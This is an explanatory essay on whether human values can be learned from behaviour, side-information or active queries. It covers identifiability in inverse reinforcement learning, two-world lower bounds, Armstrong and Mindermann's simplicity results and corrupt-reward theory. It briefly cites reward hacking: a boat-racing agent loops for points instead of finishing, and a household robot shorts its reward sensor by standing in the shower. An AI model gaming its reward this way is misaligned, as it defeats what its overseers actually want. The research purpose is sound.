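# Can human values be learned from side-information or active questions? Impossibility results and their limits

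## What it means for values to be unlearnable

Value learning is the problem of getting a machine to work out what a person wants from evidence about that person, so that it can act accordingly. Researchers took it up because objectives written by hand tend to go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race. The alternative is to let the machine infer the objective. Inverse reinforcement learning, which goes back to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, looks for goals that would explain what a person does. The training of language models is now partly based on a similar idea. Most AI companies fine-tune them to follow human preferences, according to *Learning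 Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute.

Several theorists have proved that some kinds of evidence cannot determine what a person values, no matter how much of it a machine collects. Two possible remedies are to give the machine extra facts or to let it ask its own questions. Whether either works depends on details of the set-up, which a small example can show.

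### The man, the cake and the shopping robot

A man says he wants to lose weight but eats cake every night. In world A, he values cake above being thin and acts on that preference; he talks about losing weight because his friends like to hear it. In world B, he values his health but is too weak-willed to resist the cake. A household robot does his shopping and can bring home either cake or fruit.

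Three mathematical objects describe the man. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how good it is by his own values, and serves as the formal stand-in for "values". A policy is a complete rule of behaviour: it fixes what he does in every situation. A decision rule turns a reward function into a policy, and all his biases and mistakes sit inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the decision rule a "planner". They write $R$ for the reward function, $\pi$ for the policy and $p$ for the planner, and call the pair $(p, R)$ compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$. Here

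$$p_A(R_A) = p_B(R_B) = \pi,$$

where $\pi$ is "talk about dieting, then eat cake". Both pairs are compatible with everything the man does. (So are a great many others, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some decision rule connects any reward function to any policy.) The setting takes for granted that there is a fact about which pair is the true one.

Regret measures how badly the robot serves him. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, it is the true reward that an agent misses out on, compared with an optimal agent that knows which world it is in. Suppose the right purchase is worth 1 to the man each day and the wrong one 0. The robot's daily regret is then:

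| The robot buys | World A (he values cake) | World B (he values health) |
|---|---|---|
| cake | 0 | 1 |
| fruit | 1 | 0 |

### What the robot can learn from

Observed behaviour consists of the record of evenings and cakes and the man's remarks at dinner, since talk is behaviour too. A label is a piece of data that contains the judgement the robot has to learn, such as "fruit tonight is better for me than cake". Labels can be false, as this one would be in world A, with friends at the table. Unlabelled data comes from the same domain but contains no such judgement, such as a million photographs of other people's dinners or a table of calories.

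Side-information is evidence about a person's values from outside the main data source. If a robot sees a man eat cake every night, his sister might tell it that he means what he says before breakfast, or that he has never been able to resist cake. With the second remark, she doesn't judge what he values, but she removes the robot's reason for treating the nightly cake as a preference.

A passive robot only observes the man's evenings, while an active one chooses its queries, meaning questions or tests, based on what it has already seen. For example, it could ask the man each morning to order that evening's dessert. Suppose he orders cake in world A but fruit in world B, where no cake is in sight at that hour to tempt him. The robot could then distinguish the two worlds after one morning, which it could not do after watching ten years of evenings. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*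 (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of learning as a loop. In each round the learner picks a decision, the environment returns an observation that depends on that decision, and the learner may use the whole history to pick the next one.

A query helps only if its answer would differ between the worlds. Suppose that in world A, too, the man orders fruit in the morning, for the same reason that he talks about dieting. The order slips then fit both worlds equally well, like the rest of the evidence.

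### What an impossibility theorem has to fix

"Human values are unlearnable" is too loose for anyone to prove. Chen and colleagues give a general form that covers passive and active learning alike:

$$\inf_{\mathsf{ALG}} \; \sup_{M} \; \mathbb{E}^{M,\mathsf{ALG}}\,[L(M, X)]$$

Here $M$ is a possible world, $\mathsf{ALG}$ is a learner, $X$ is everything the learner sees and does, and $L$ is the loss. Read from right to left, the expression takes the expected loss of one learner in one world, then that learner's worst expected loss across all worlds, then the smallest such worst-case loss across all learners. An impossibility theorem gives a lower bound on this number, and proving one requires settling five things.

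Whether values can be learned depends partly on the hypothesis class, the set of worlds that the learner considers possible. If the class contains only world A, the robot buys cake and never errs. If it contains every conceivable world, the robot has no basis for choosing what to buy. Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that may be corrupt in any way. Most of the interesting questions concern classes between these extremes.

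The evidence channel determines what the learner can observe in each world. A theorem that values are unlearnable through one channel doesn't show that they are unlearnable through another. The author must also say whether the theorem covers every rule that maps evidence to action, however slow, or only fast learners, or only passive ones.

Failure must also be defined carefully. Chen and colleagues distinguish the regret accumulated during learning from the shortfall of the final choice once learning is over. A robot that buys the wrong dessert for a year as an experiment, then always buys the right one, has high accumulated regret but no shortfall in its final choice.

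Last, the claim may concern the worst case or the typical case. Suppose that 99 in 100 men who behave like this one live in world A. A robot that always buys cake has a worst-case regret of 1 a day and an average regret of 0.01. In *Lecture 21*, a set of course notes on lower bounds, Krishnamurthy (2017) explains why theorists usually take the worst case. Fixing a single world in advance makes the problem trivial, because some learner will happen to give the right answer for that world. Averaging over worlds gives a useful criterion, but it is unclear how much weight to give each world. This is especially difficult for values, because the figure of 99 in 100 would have to come from some source other than watching more men eat cake.

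### The two-world argument

The simplest way to prove that a learner must fail is to exhibit two worlds with different values and the same evidence. Let $L_A(a)$ and $L_B(a)$ be the regret of action $a$ in world A and world B, and suppose that no action is good in both, in the sense that for every $a$

$$L_A(a) + L_B(a) \ge \Delta > 0.$$

The robot's choice can depend only on its evidence and perhaps on a coin toss. The evidence is the same in both worlds, so the robot takes each action with the same probability in both. Averaging the inequality over those probabilities gives

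$$\mathbb{E}[L_A] + \mathbb{E}[L_B] \ge \Delta.$$

The robot's losses in the two worlds add up to at least $\Delta$, so it must lose at least $\Delta/2$, half the gap, in at least one of them.

In the kitchen example, a robot that buys cake with probability $q$ has an expected daily regret of $1-q$ in world A and $q$ in world B. These always sum to 1, so at least one of them is $1/2$ or more. The robot gets the best worst-case guarantee by tossing a fair coin, which still loses an average of half a point every day, forever, in either world.

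The proof holds regardless of the robot's intelligence, its computing power or the length of its records. It also holds if the robot can make active queries, provided the answers to all available queries match in both worlds. The robot has seen nothing when it picks its first query, so it picks in the same way in both worlds. Because the answers match, it also picks its next query in the same way, and so on.

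The argument is weaker than it may seem in two respects. It doesn't establish which of the two worlds goes badly, and a robot that buys cake on a hunch does perfectly well if the world is A. The size of the guaranteed loss also depends on $\Delta$. If the shop also sold a small fruit tart that gave the man only 0.2 less reward than the best purchase in either world, the gap would shrink to 0.4 and the guaranteed loss to 0.2, because the tart is a decent compromise. If the only difference between the worlds were that every reward was twice as large in B, the same purchase would be best in both and the gap would vanish. Armstrong and Mindermann set aside that kind of ambiguity as harmless, since rescaling a reward function doesn't change the order of preferences. A learner can therefore fail to recover the exact reward function and still act without regret.

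### When the evidence differs a little

In practice, two worlds rarely produce exactly the same evidence. Suppose the man sighs after his cake on 40% of evenings in world A and 60% in world B. Theorists measure such differences by the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the two worlds' probabilities for any one event. For a single evening it is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. A distance of 0 means that the evidence can't distinguish the worlds, and a distance of 1 means that it always reveals which world is the true one.

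The earlier proof survives on whatever the two worlds have in common. For each possible piece of evidence, take the smaller of its two probabilities and add these up: 0.4 for a sigh plus 0.4 for silence makes 0.8, which is exactly $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. On that shared part the robot faces the same dilemma as before. The result is the bound that Han (2021), in *Lecture 7*, a Stanford lecture on what statisticians call Le Cam's two-point method, states as

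$$\text{worst-case loss} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

With $\Delta = 1$, one evening of evidence lowers the floor from 0.5 with no evidence to $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. A robot that buys fruit after a sigh and cake after silence reaches this floor, since its expected regret is 0.4 in either world.

If the evenings are independent, the robot does best to go by the majority, and the lower bound on its error for the next purchase drops to about 0.15 after 25 evenings and about 0.02 after 101. If the signal is weaker, with sighs on 49.5% of evenings in world A and 50.5% in world B, reaching 0.02 takes about 42,000 evenings, or 115 years. If the rates are equal, no number of evenings is enough to reach it.

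The calculation is harder for an active learner. Chen and colleagues point out that the information it gathers depends on its own choices over many rounds, so nobody can calculate the distance between the two bodies of evidence without knowing how the learner behaves. Han shows a standard way to handle this for a learner that has $T$ trials to find the best of $K$ options. The prover first works out how the learner divides its trials in a world where option 1 is best. Some other option must then receive, on average, at most $T/(K-1)$ of them. With 50 options and 490 trials, that is 10. The prover then builds a second world that differs only in making this rarely tried option the best, and the learner has hardly any evidence about the difference. The proof can therefore use a different pair of worlds for each learner, as long as every learner has such a pair.

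### Four barriers

An attempt to learn human values can fail for largely unrelated reasons, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

Identification is a barrier to learning values when the evidence fits several reward functions equally well and acting on the wrong one would be harmful. Values are identifiable if unlimited evidence of the given kind would determine them. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* isolates this question by giving the learner unlimited computation and data, including the power to place a person in a simulated world with false memories and record what they do. Any ambiguity that remains is a problem of identification alone. UK AISI treats the general question as open. It asks in its agenda when the true reward function is identifiable from any data an agent could ever get, and whether a learner that cannot identify the function exactly could at least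 find upper and lower bounds tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

The number of queries needed is a separate problem from identifiability, and UK AISI lists it as one. With sigh rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, the man's values are identifiable, but the robot would need 115 years to learn them, which is longer than he will live. A better-chosen query, such as the morning order, might cut that to a day, but it would not help with the man whose answers are the same in both worlds.

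The robot may be unable to compute the man's values even when it has plenty of evidence. Suppose his reward depends on which of 300 foods he likes, and on how they go together. There are $2^{300}$ possible patterns of likes, or about $10^{90}$. His answers might single out one pattern, yet the robot would have no practical way to find it unless the patterns had some structure that allowed a shortcut. The two-world argument applies even to learners with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address this problem. Proving that the problem is computationally hard would require other tools, and even then a faster method might exist for the values people really have.

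Idealised settings obscure the damage a machine could do before it has learned human values. The same essay notes that, in practice, a machine might act on its estimate of a utility function before the estimate has converged, a problem theorists can ignore when they assume unlimited data and computation. The learning itself can also do harm. If the only way to tell the two worlds apart is to keep buying the man cake until he falls ill, and then see whether he minds, the robot can learn his values only by damaging his health, which may be what he values most. Many theorems exclude such cases by assumption. Everitt and colleagues assume for part of their analysis that the agent can never get stuck in a trap, and concede that such conditions typically fail outside toy problems. UK AISI lists as an unsolved problem whether any algorithm can drive its average regret towards zero when the environment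 contains irreversible traps and may also lie outside the hypothesis class.

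## What behaviour alone reveals about values

Whether behaviour identifies a person's values depends on what the observer already knows about how that person's values lead to actions. If the robot in the kitchen knew that the man always does what is best by his own values, it could rule out world B, which requires him to have a weak will, and buy cake. It still wouldn't know how much more he values cake than fruit, or what to buy if the shop had neither.

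### Working back from actions to rewards

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm takes a policy, an environment and an assumed decision rule, and searches for reward functions that would have led to the policy. The environment consists of the states a person can be in, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

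The simplest assumption is that he acts optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy in that case. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

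Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities if he takes action $a$ everywhere, and $P_\pi$ is the same table for his actual policy. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the total discounted reward he can expect from each state if he follows his policy. So the inequality requires that he would never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to his policy.

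Many reward functions usually satisfy this condition, and $R = 0$ always does, because a person who is indifferent to everything can do anything without making a mistake. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a definite answer, but the data fit the rejected reward functions equally well.

Amin and Singh separate the harmless part of this ambiguity from the rest. Rescaling the rewards or adding the same constant to each does not change what an optimal agent does in any environment, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and they include the all-zero reward function in it because no experiment can exclude that function. They call the rest experimental unidentifiability, where two reward functions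 express different preferences but lead to the same behaviour in the environment the person happens to be in.

### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent on a grid with walls. From any starting square, it takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through y whenever doing so adds no steps. An observer who can only watch the agent in this one maze can't tell which is true.

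An observer who can move the walls can learn more, because each new maze narrows the range of possible values for y relative to x. In one of their mazes, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y. Suppose the distances are exactly 11 and 4, the discount factor is 0.9, and nothing else of value lies on either route. Then y must be worth at least $0.9^{7} \approx 0.48$ times as much as x. If y were 4 steps away and x were 6 steps away in another maze, and the agent went to x, then y could be worth at most $0.9^2 = 0.81$ times as much as x.

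Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can create any environment can find the agent's reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from the choice of units. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, in a knockout tournament, to find the best and worst states. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent.

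If a single number describes how much the man likes each of 300 foods, the tournament needs 9 rounds to find his favourite and at most 9 more to find the one he likes least. Seven rounds of gambles then place every other food to within 1% of the range between those two. That makes 25 experiments, but each involves many choices because the observer sees what the man would do in every state. Amin and Singh concede that nobody controls a person's surroundings to this extent. They also tested observers who could only build walls, on 10-by-10 grids with one square worth 10 points and five worth 1. With only one maze, the best of 1,300 methods misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average.

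Other researchers have found conditions that are easier for the observer to meet. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how to resolve the ambiguity for agents whose choices contain a certain kind of randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether watching several experts is enough, based on the rank of a matrix built from their environments. In experiments on 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the test showed every time that the reward function was identifiable up to an added constant.

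### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when a robot can do without the exact reward function. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a person with reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the robot wants to compute from $R$, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

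$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

One harmless change to the reward is potential shaping. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The person gains reward on entering a state and loses it again on leaving. Over a whole life these changes cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where he started, so they give him no reason to act differently.

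A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. A common model of mistakes is Boltzmann rationality, in which he chooses better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A(s,a)},$$

where $A(s,a)$ measures how good action $a$ is in state $s$ compared with the best one, and $\beta$ measures how reliably he chooses well. If he is perfectly rational and eats cake every night, the robot learns only that cake is best. If instead he is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, and he eats cake on 73 evenings in 100 and fruit on 27, the robot learns that cake is worth about 1 more, because $\ln(73/27) \approx 1$. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy leaves only potential shaping and one other freedom. They find the same pattern in comparisons between two courses of action: a noisy judge reveals how much better one is, while a perfect judge reveals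 only which is better. But they warn that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

The other freedom is more troublesome. Suppose the man orders a café's "surprise pudding", which is equally likely to be cake or fruit. His reward might be 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, or 0 and 1, or 101 and −100. The average is 0.5 in each case, so his orders are the same. The differences don't matter while the odds stay even. If the café then switches to serving only fruit, the pudding is worth 0, 1 or −100 to him, and we cannot tell which from his past behaviour.

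Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the environment where a robot learns and the one where it acts, the learned reward can be wrong by any amount. The result requires reward functions that can depend on the outcome as well as the state and action. It also requires the robot to consider it possible that cake from a surprise pudding is worth something quite different from cake ordered by name, which most people would immediately rule out. The theorem is still a problem for robots meant to help in new circumstances, because watching someone in familiar ones doesn't show that the cake is worth about the same either way.

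All of these results assume that the decision rule is known. Real people discount the future inconsistently, fear losses and forget things. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human decisions will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. In an essay, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse argues that the usefulness of inverse reinforcement learning depends on whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred values. If the two errors are roughly proportional, the method may be a feasible way to learn human preferences, and it has far more data to draw on than methods that need people to rate things. If they aren't, he thinks researchers should probably give up on it.

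### Letting the decision rule vary

The robot might try to get round the problem by learning the man's biases from data along with his values. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this approach in the easiest case, where the robot knows the man's policy perfectly. The robot then has nothing more to learn from watching him and only has to split the policy into a decision rule $p$ and a reward function $R$.

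Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their Theorem 1 that some decision rule connects any reward function to any policy. For the proof, let $p$ be the rule that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. So the man's behaviour is compatible with his loving cake, hating cake, or caring only about something unrelated. Moving the walls doesn't help this time, because $\pi$ already covers how he would behave in every maze. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that a robot in this position can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

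The main part of the paper argues that a preference for simple explanations, usually known as Occam's razor, does not solve the robot's problem. Without that argument, the theorem is not very alarming. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists cope by preferring simple ones. A robot could likewise choose the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits, and it seems plausible that "he likes cake, and his friends approve of dieting" would beat any explanation involving Belgian spoons.

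### Three bad explanations of the cake

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a person. Two of them use a reward function $R_\pi$, built from the policy, that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

In the indifferent explanation, $(p_\pi, 0)$, the man values nothing. He would talk about dieting and eat cake whatever his values were. Every outcome is worth 0 to him, so the robot incurs no regret whether it brings home cake, fruit or anything else.

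Under the greedy explanation, $(p_g, R_\pi)$, he is perfectly rational. The greedy decision rule $p_g$ picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to exactly what he does. Under this explanation, he wants to talk about dieting at dinner, wants to eat cake an hour later, and wants to trip if he trips on the stairs. A robot that accepts it will buy cake and will never find anything in his life to improve, because it will assume he never makes a mistake.

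The anti-greedy explanation, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, reverses both parts. Everything he does is now worth −1, everything else is worth 0, and he always picks the action with the lowest reward. Under this explanation, he eats cake and talks about dieting because he hates both. A robot that believed this would take away the cake and try to stop him from talking about dieting.

The same reversal works on sensible explanations. For any decision rule $p$, define $-p$ as the rule that does with a reward function what $p$ does with its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The two minus signs then cancel:

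$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

In world B, the man values his health but can't resist cake. In the reversed version, he wants to ruin his health. Eating cake every night is one of the few things he does that serves this goal, and he makes a mistake whenever he wears a seat belt or takes his medicine. Both versions predict exactly the same behaviour, so the robot can't reject the reversed one for fitting his behaviour less well.

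### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They write it $K_L$ because it depends on the programming language $L$. This leaves a loophole, because somebody could design a language in which the true explanation of the man has the description "0" and every other explanation takes millions of characters. The complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and theorists have never agreed on which languages are reasonable.

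Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language with short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a decision rule to a reward function, turning a policy into $p_\pi$ or $R_\pi$, and negating both halves of a pair. A language is $c$-reasonable if turning any pair into one of the three bad explanations, or into its own negative, adds at most $c$ to its complexity. In ordinary programming languages, $c$ should be small. Finding the action with the highest reward, for instance, takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

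Proposition 7 then follows quickly. Let $(p, R)$ be the simplest pair of all that fits the man's behaviour. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives his policy $\pi$, and wrapping $\pi$ gives any of the three bad explanations. For the indifferent one, this means that

$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p, R) + c,$$

and the same bound holds for the other two. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and the bad ones contain almost nothing else.

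By Proposition 8, the complexities of $(p, R)$ and the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ differ by at most $c$, because adding or removing the two minus signs increases complexity by at most $c$. The robot therefore can't rely on simplicity to find out whether the man wants to be healthy or ill.

Some obvious fixes fail. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude the indifferent explanation, whose reward function is zero everywhere, and limiting only the complexity of the decision rule doesn't exclude the greedy one, whose rule is a single short search. Requiring the reward function and decision rule to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it could still allow a mixture, such as the indifferent explanation for half of the man's situations and the greedy one for the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the problem remains if the complexity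 measure accounts for how long the programs run.

Rohin Shah was more cautious about the argument. He introduced Armstrong's informal version of it, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, for a series on value learning. He pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method engineers use to make models prefer simple answers, but he took it as suggestive evidence that those methods would fail too.

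### What is proved and what is argued

Propositions 7 and 8 prove that, in any $c$-reasonable language, the bad explanations are about as simple as the simplest explanation. They don't prove that the sensible explanation is more complex. If the sensible explanation happened to be the simplest, a robot looking for the shortest description could still find it.

How much this matters depends on the size of $c$. Theorists usually turn complexity into probability by giving an explanation of length $K$ bits a weight of $2^{-K}$. If the simplest explanation takes 1,000,000 bits and $c$ is 50, the indifferent one takes at most 1,000,050. The lengths are nearly equal, but the weights could differ by a factor of as much as $2^{50}$, or about a thousand trillion. The argument that Occam's razor misleads the robot therefore also requires sensible explanations to be longer than the bad ones by a good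 margin. Armstrong and Mindermann propose a claim of this kind as Conjecture 9 but don't prove it, partly because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

They offer three reasons to believe it. One is that human irrationality takes a lot of detail to describe. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies between people. The bad explanations need no such detail, since they treat either all of the person's actions as mistakes or none of them.

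A further reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers who know everything the man would do can still disagree about his values, choosing between their accounts requires information that his behaviour doesn't contain. The last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to preferences and haven't found one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative but not a proof.

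The evidence from disagreement is weaker than it looks. Suppose there are a million sensible explanations of the man and no simple way to choose among them. Picking out any one takes about 20 extra bits, so each has about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have, but their combined weight is unchanged. The group would be unlikely only if it took a long program to specify what makes an explanation sensible. The messiness of human bias and the long failure to find a formula both suggest that it would, so the conjecture is plausible, but nobody has measured the length of that program, even roughly.

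### How people manage it

The natural objection is that people work out what others want all the time. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that relationships and markets depend on it. The man's sister has seen no more of his behaviour than a perfect observer would, yet she would not conclude that he wants to be ill.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people can do this and that their judgements often match. They reply that the theorem also applies to human observers, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The sister assumes that people generally want to be well, and that a habit someone complains about may be one he would rather not have. She could not have learned this from a record of his evenings, however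 long. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's point that statements about what is do not imply statements about what ought to be without a further premise.

Several commenters thought the necessary assumptions were too easy to find for the theorem to matter much. One said he had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself. He made a sandwich, which seemed to him enough to reject any theory on which he always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong agreed that a few remarks of this kind eliminate the bad explanations in his post. But he answered that a vast number of other wrong reward functions remain, many simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all by example would amount to writing out the man's values by hand. The commenter replied that each test also removes a large share of the harmful candidates, and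 the two never settled how many tests would be enough.

More general assumptions also have problems. Another commenter proposed looking for a simple reward function that people's actions serve well, but noticed that this tends to pick out simple intermediate goals, such as maximising entropy. Another worry was that human actions might, for reasons nobody yet understands, be making the future worse than random actions would. A machine that assumed people are better than chance at getting what they want would then infer that they want the worse future.

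Both sides accept the theorem's conclusion that the robot must assume something. They disagree about how much it must assume and how badly things go if an assumption is slightly wrong, and the theorem doesn't settle either question. Armstrong told a critic that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work and hoped to get around the impossibility result.

### Looking inside the person

A policy specifies what someone would do, but not how they decide to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this missing information would help. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this decision. If Alice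 were a computer program, one could tell from the code whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

Reading the code works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance, and brains have no such labels. Armstrong's post uses a simple machine to show that even complete knowledge of its workings may not be enough to identify its values. The machine presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a different button. The whole program is known, but it fits three descriptions of what the switch did: it overrode what the machine wanted, like forced brain surgery; it freed the machine from a constraint; or it changed what the machine enjoys.

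One commenter answered that for a living creature this would be a question for biology, because one could check whether the switch damaged its evolutionary fitness. But that would substitute evolutionary fitness for the creature's own goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann had already rejected a similar idea, arguing that the two are certainly not the same.

### A person who is still learning what he likes

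In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study one case between a fully known decision rule and a completely unknown one. A person doesn't yet know what he likes and finds out by trying things. He experiences the rewards, while an observer sees only his choices and has to estimate his reward function as he learns. What the observer can learn depends on what it may assume about how he learns.

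Suppose the robot may assume only that the man it observes is a no-regret learner, meaning that his average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time. The robot can then learn to choose nearly as well as he does by buying, each evening, whatever he ate the evening before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot's total regret is at most 1 more than his. If his total regret over 400 evenings is 20, the robot's is at most 21, or about 0.05 an evening.

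But the robot learns nothing reliable about his other preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a two-world argument. A man who eats cake every evening from the start has no regret if cake, fruit and yoghurt are worth 1, 0 and 0 to him, and none if they are worth 1/3 each. His choices are identical in the two cases, so whatever the robot estimates, and however long it watches, its average error is at least 0.41 in at least one of them. The same problem arises for any rewards that put cake first, such as 1, 0.9 and 0 versus 1, 0 and 0.9. The robot does well while the shop has cake, but when the cake runs out it can't tell whether to buy fruit or yoghurt.

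The result changes if the man is Boltzmann-rational about his current estimate of the rewards, and the estimate converges on the truth quickly enough. He then still sometimes chooses his second and third favourites, and how often he does so reveals how much he likes them. The robot counts his choices and takes logarithms. If he eats cake on 60% of evenings, fruit on 30% and yoghurt on 10%, and $\beta = 1$, then cake is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ more than fruit, and fruit $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ more than yoghurt. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the man's own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of evenings, the total error in the robot's grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero. A similar guarantee holds when his choices affect which situations he faces next. Both guarantees are weak for things he rarely chooses. If he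 eats yoghurt once in 1,000 evenings, the bound on the error grows by a factor of at least 1,000. The researchers also conjecture that an observer could learn to predict his choices with a similar guarantee.

Both theorems rest on normative assumptions. In world B the man values his health but still eats cake every night, so his average regret never falls and he isn't a no-regret learner. A robot that assumed he was one would copy his last purchase and buy cake forever. The Boltzmann assumption can mislead the robot in a similar way. If he seldom eats fruit because he forgets about it at the back of the fridge, the robot will conclude that he doesn't much like fruit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and leave more realistic learners to future work.

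## How side-information can restore learning

One source of normative assumptions is a small amount of evidence that the robot can take as true. Everitt and colleagues worked out how much evidence is enough in a closely related problem. Their robot receives a number in each situation instead of watching a person. The number is supposed to measure how good the situation is, but it may be false.

### A reward signal that may be false

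In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. They model such cases as a Markov decision process with corrupt reward. This is the same kind of environment as in inverse reinforcement learning, except that each state $s$ has two numbers between 0 and 1, a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a reading $\hat R(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns one into the other:

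$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In the kitchen, $C_s$ might leave the true reward unchanged, while in the shower it turns every reward into 1. The robot sees only the resulting readings, but its regret depends on the true rewards.

If the corruption can take any form, the robot is lost. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half that of the worst policy there is. They prove it by pairing each world with its negation. Take any world, replace every true reward $\dot R(s)$ with $1 - \dot R(s)$, and replace every corruption function $C_s(x)$ with $C_s(1-x)$. The two changes cancel out in the readings:

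$$C_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))\big) = C_s(\dot R(s)) = \hat R(s).$$

The robot therefore sees the same things in both worlds and acts the same way. If it collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it collects $t - G$ in the second. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the first world. The highest possible total in the second is then $t - m$, and the robot's regrets in the two worlds add up to

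$$(M - G) + \big[(t - m) - (t - G)\big] = M - m.$$

So it loses at least half of $M - m$ in one of the two worlds. Since $M - m$ is also the regret of the worst policy in the first world, we get the theorem by choosing the first world to make this gap as large as possible. This is the two-world argument again, with $M - m$ in place of $\Delta$.

Suppose the robot reads a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 everywhere else. It should stay in the shower if the readings are true, and stay out if the true rewards are the reverse. Over 100 steps, any policy's losses in these two cases add up to 100, so it loses at least 50 in one of them. Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, because if every corruption function is allowed, the readings have no fixed connection to the true rewards.

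### Why generous assumptions may not be enough

They then make the problem much easier with several assumptions. Some states are safe, meaning that their readings are certainly true, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory. The other states are risky, and at most $q$ of them are corrupt. The robot can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. Good states are also common: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

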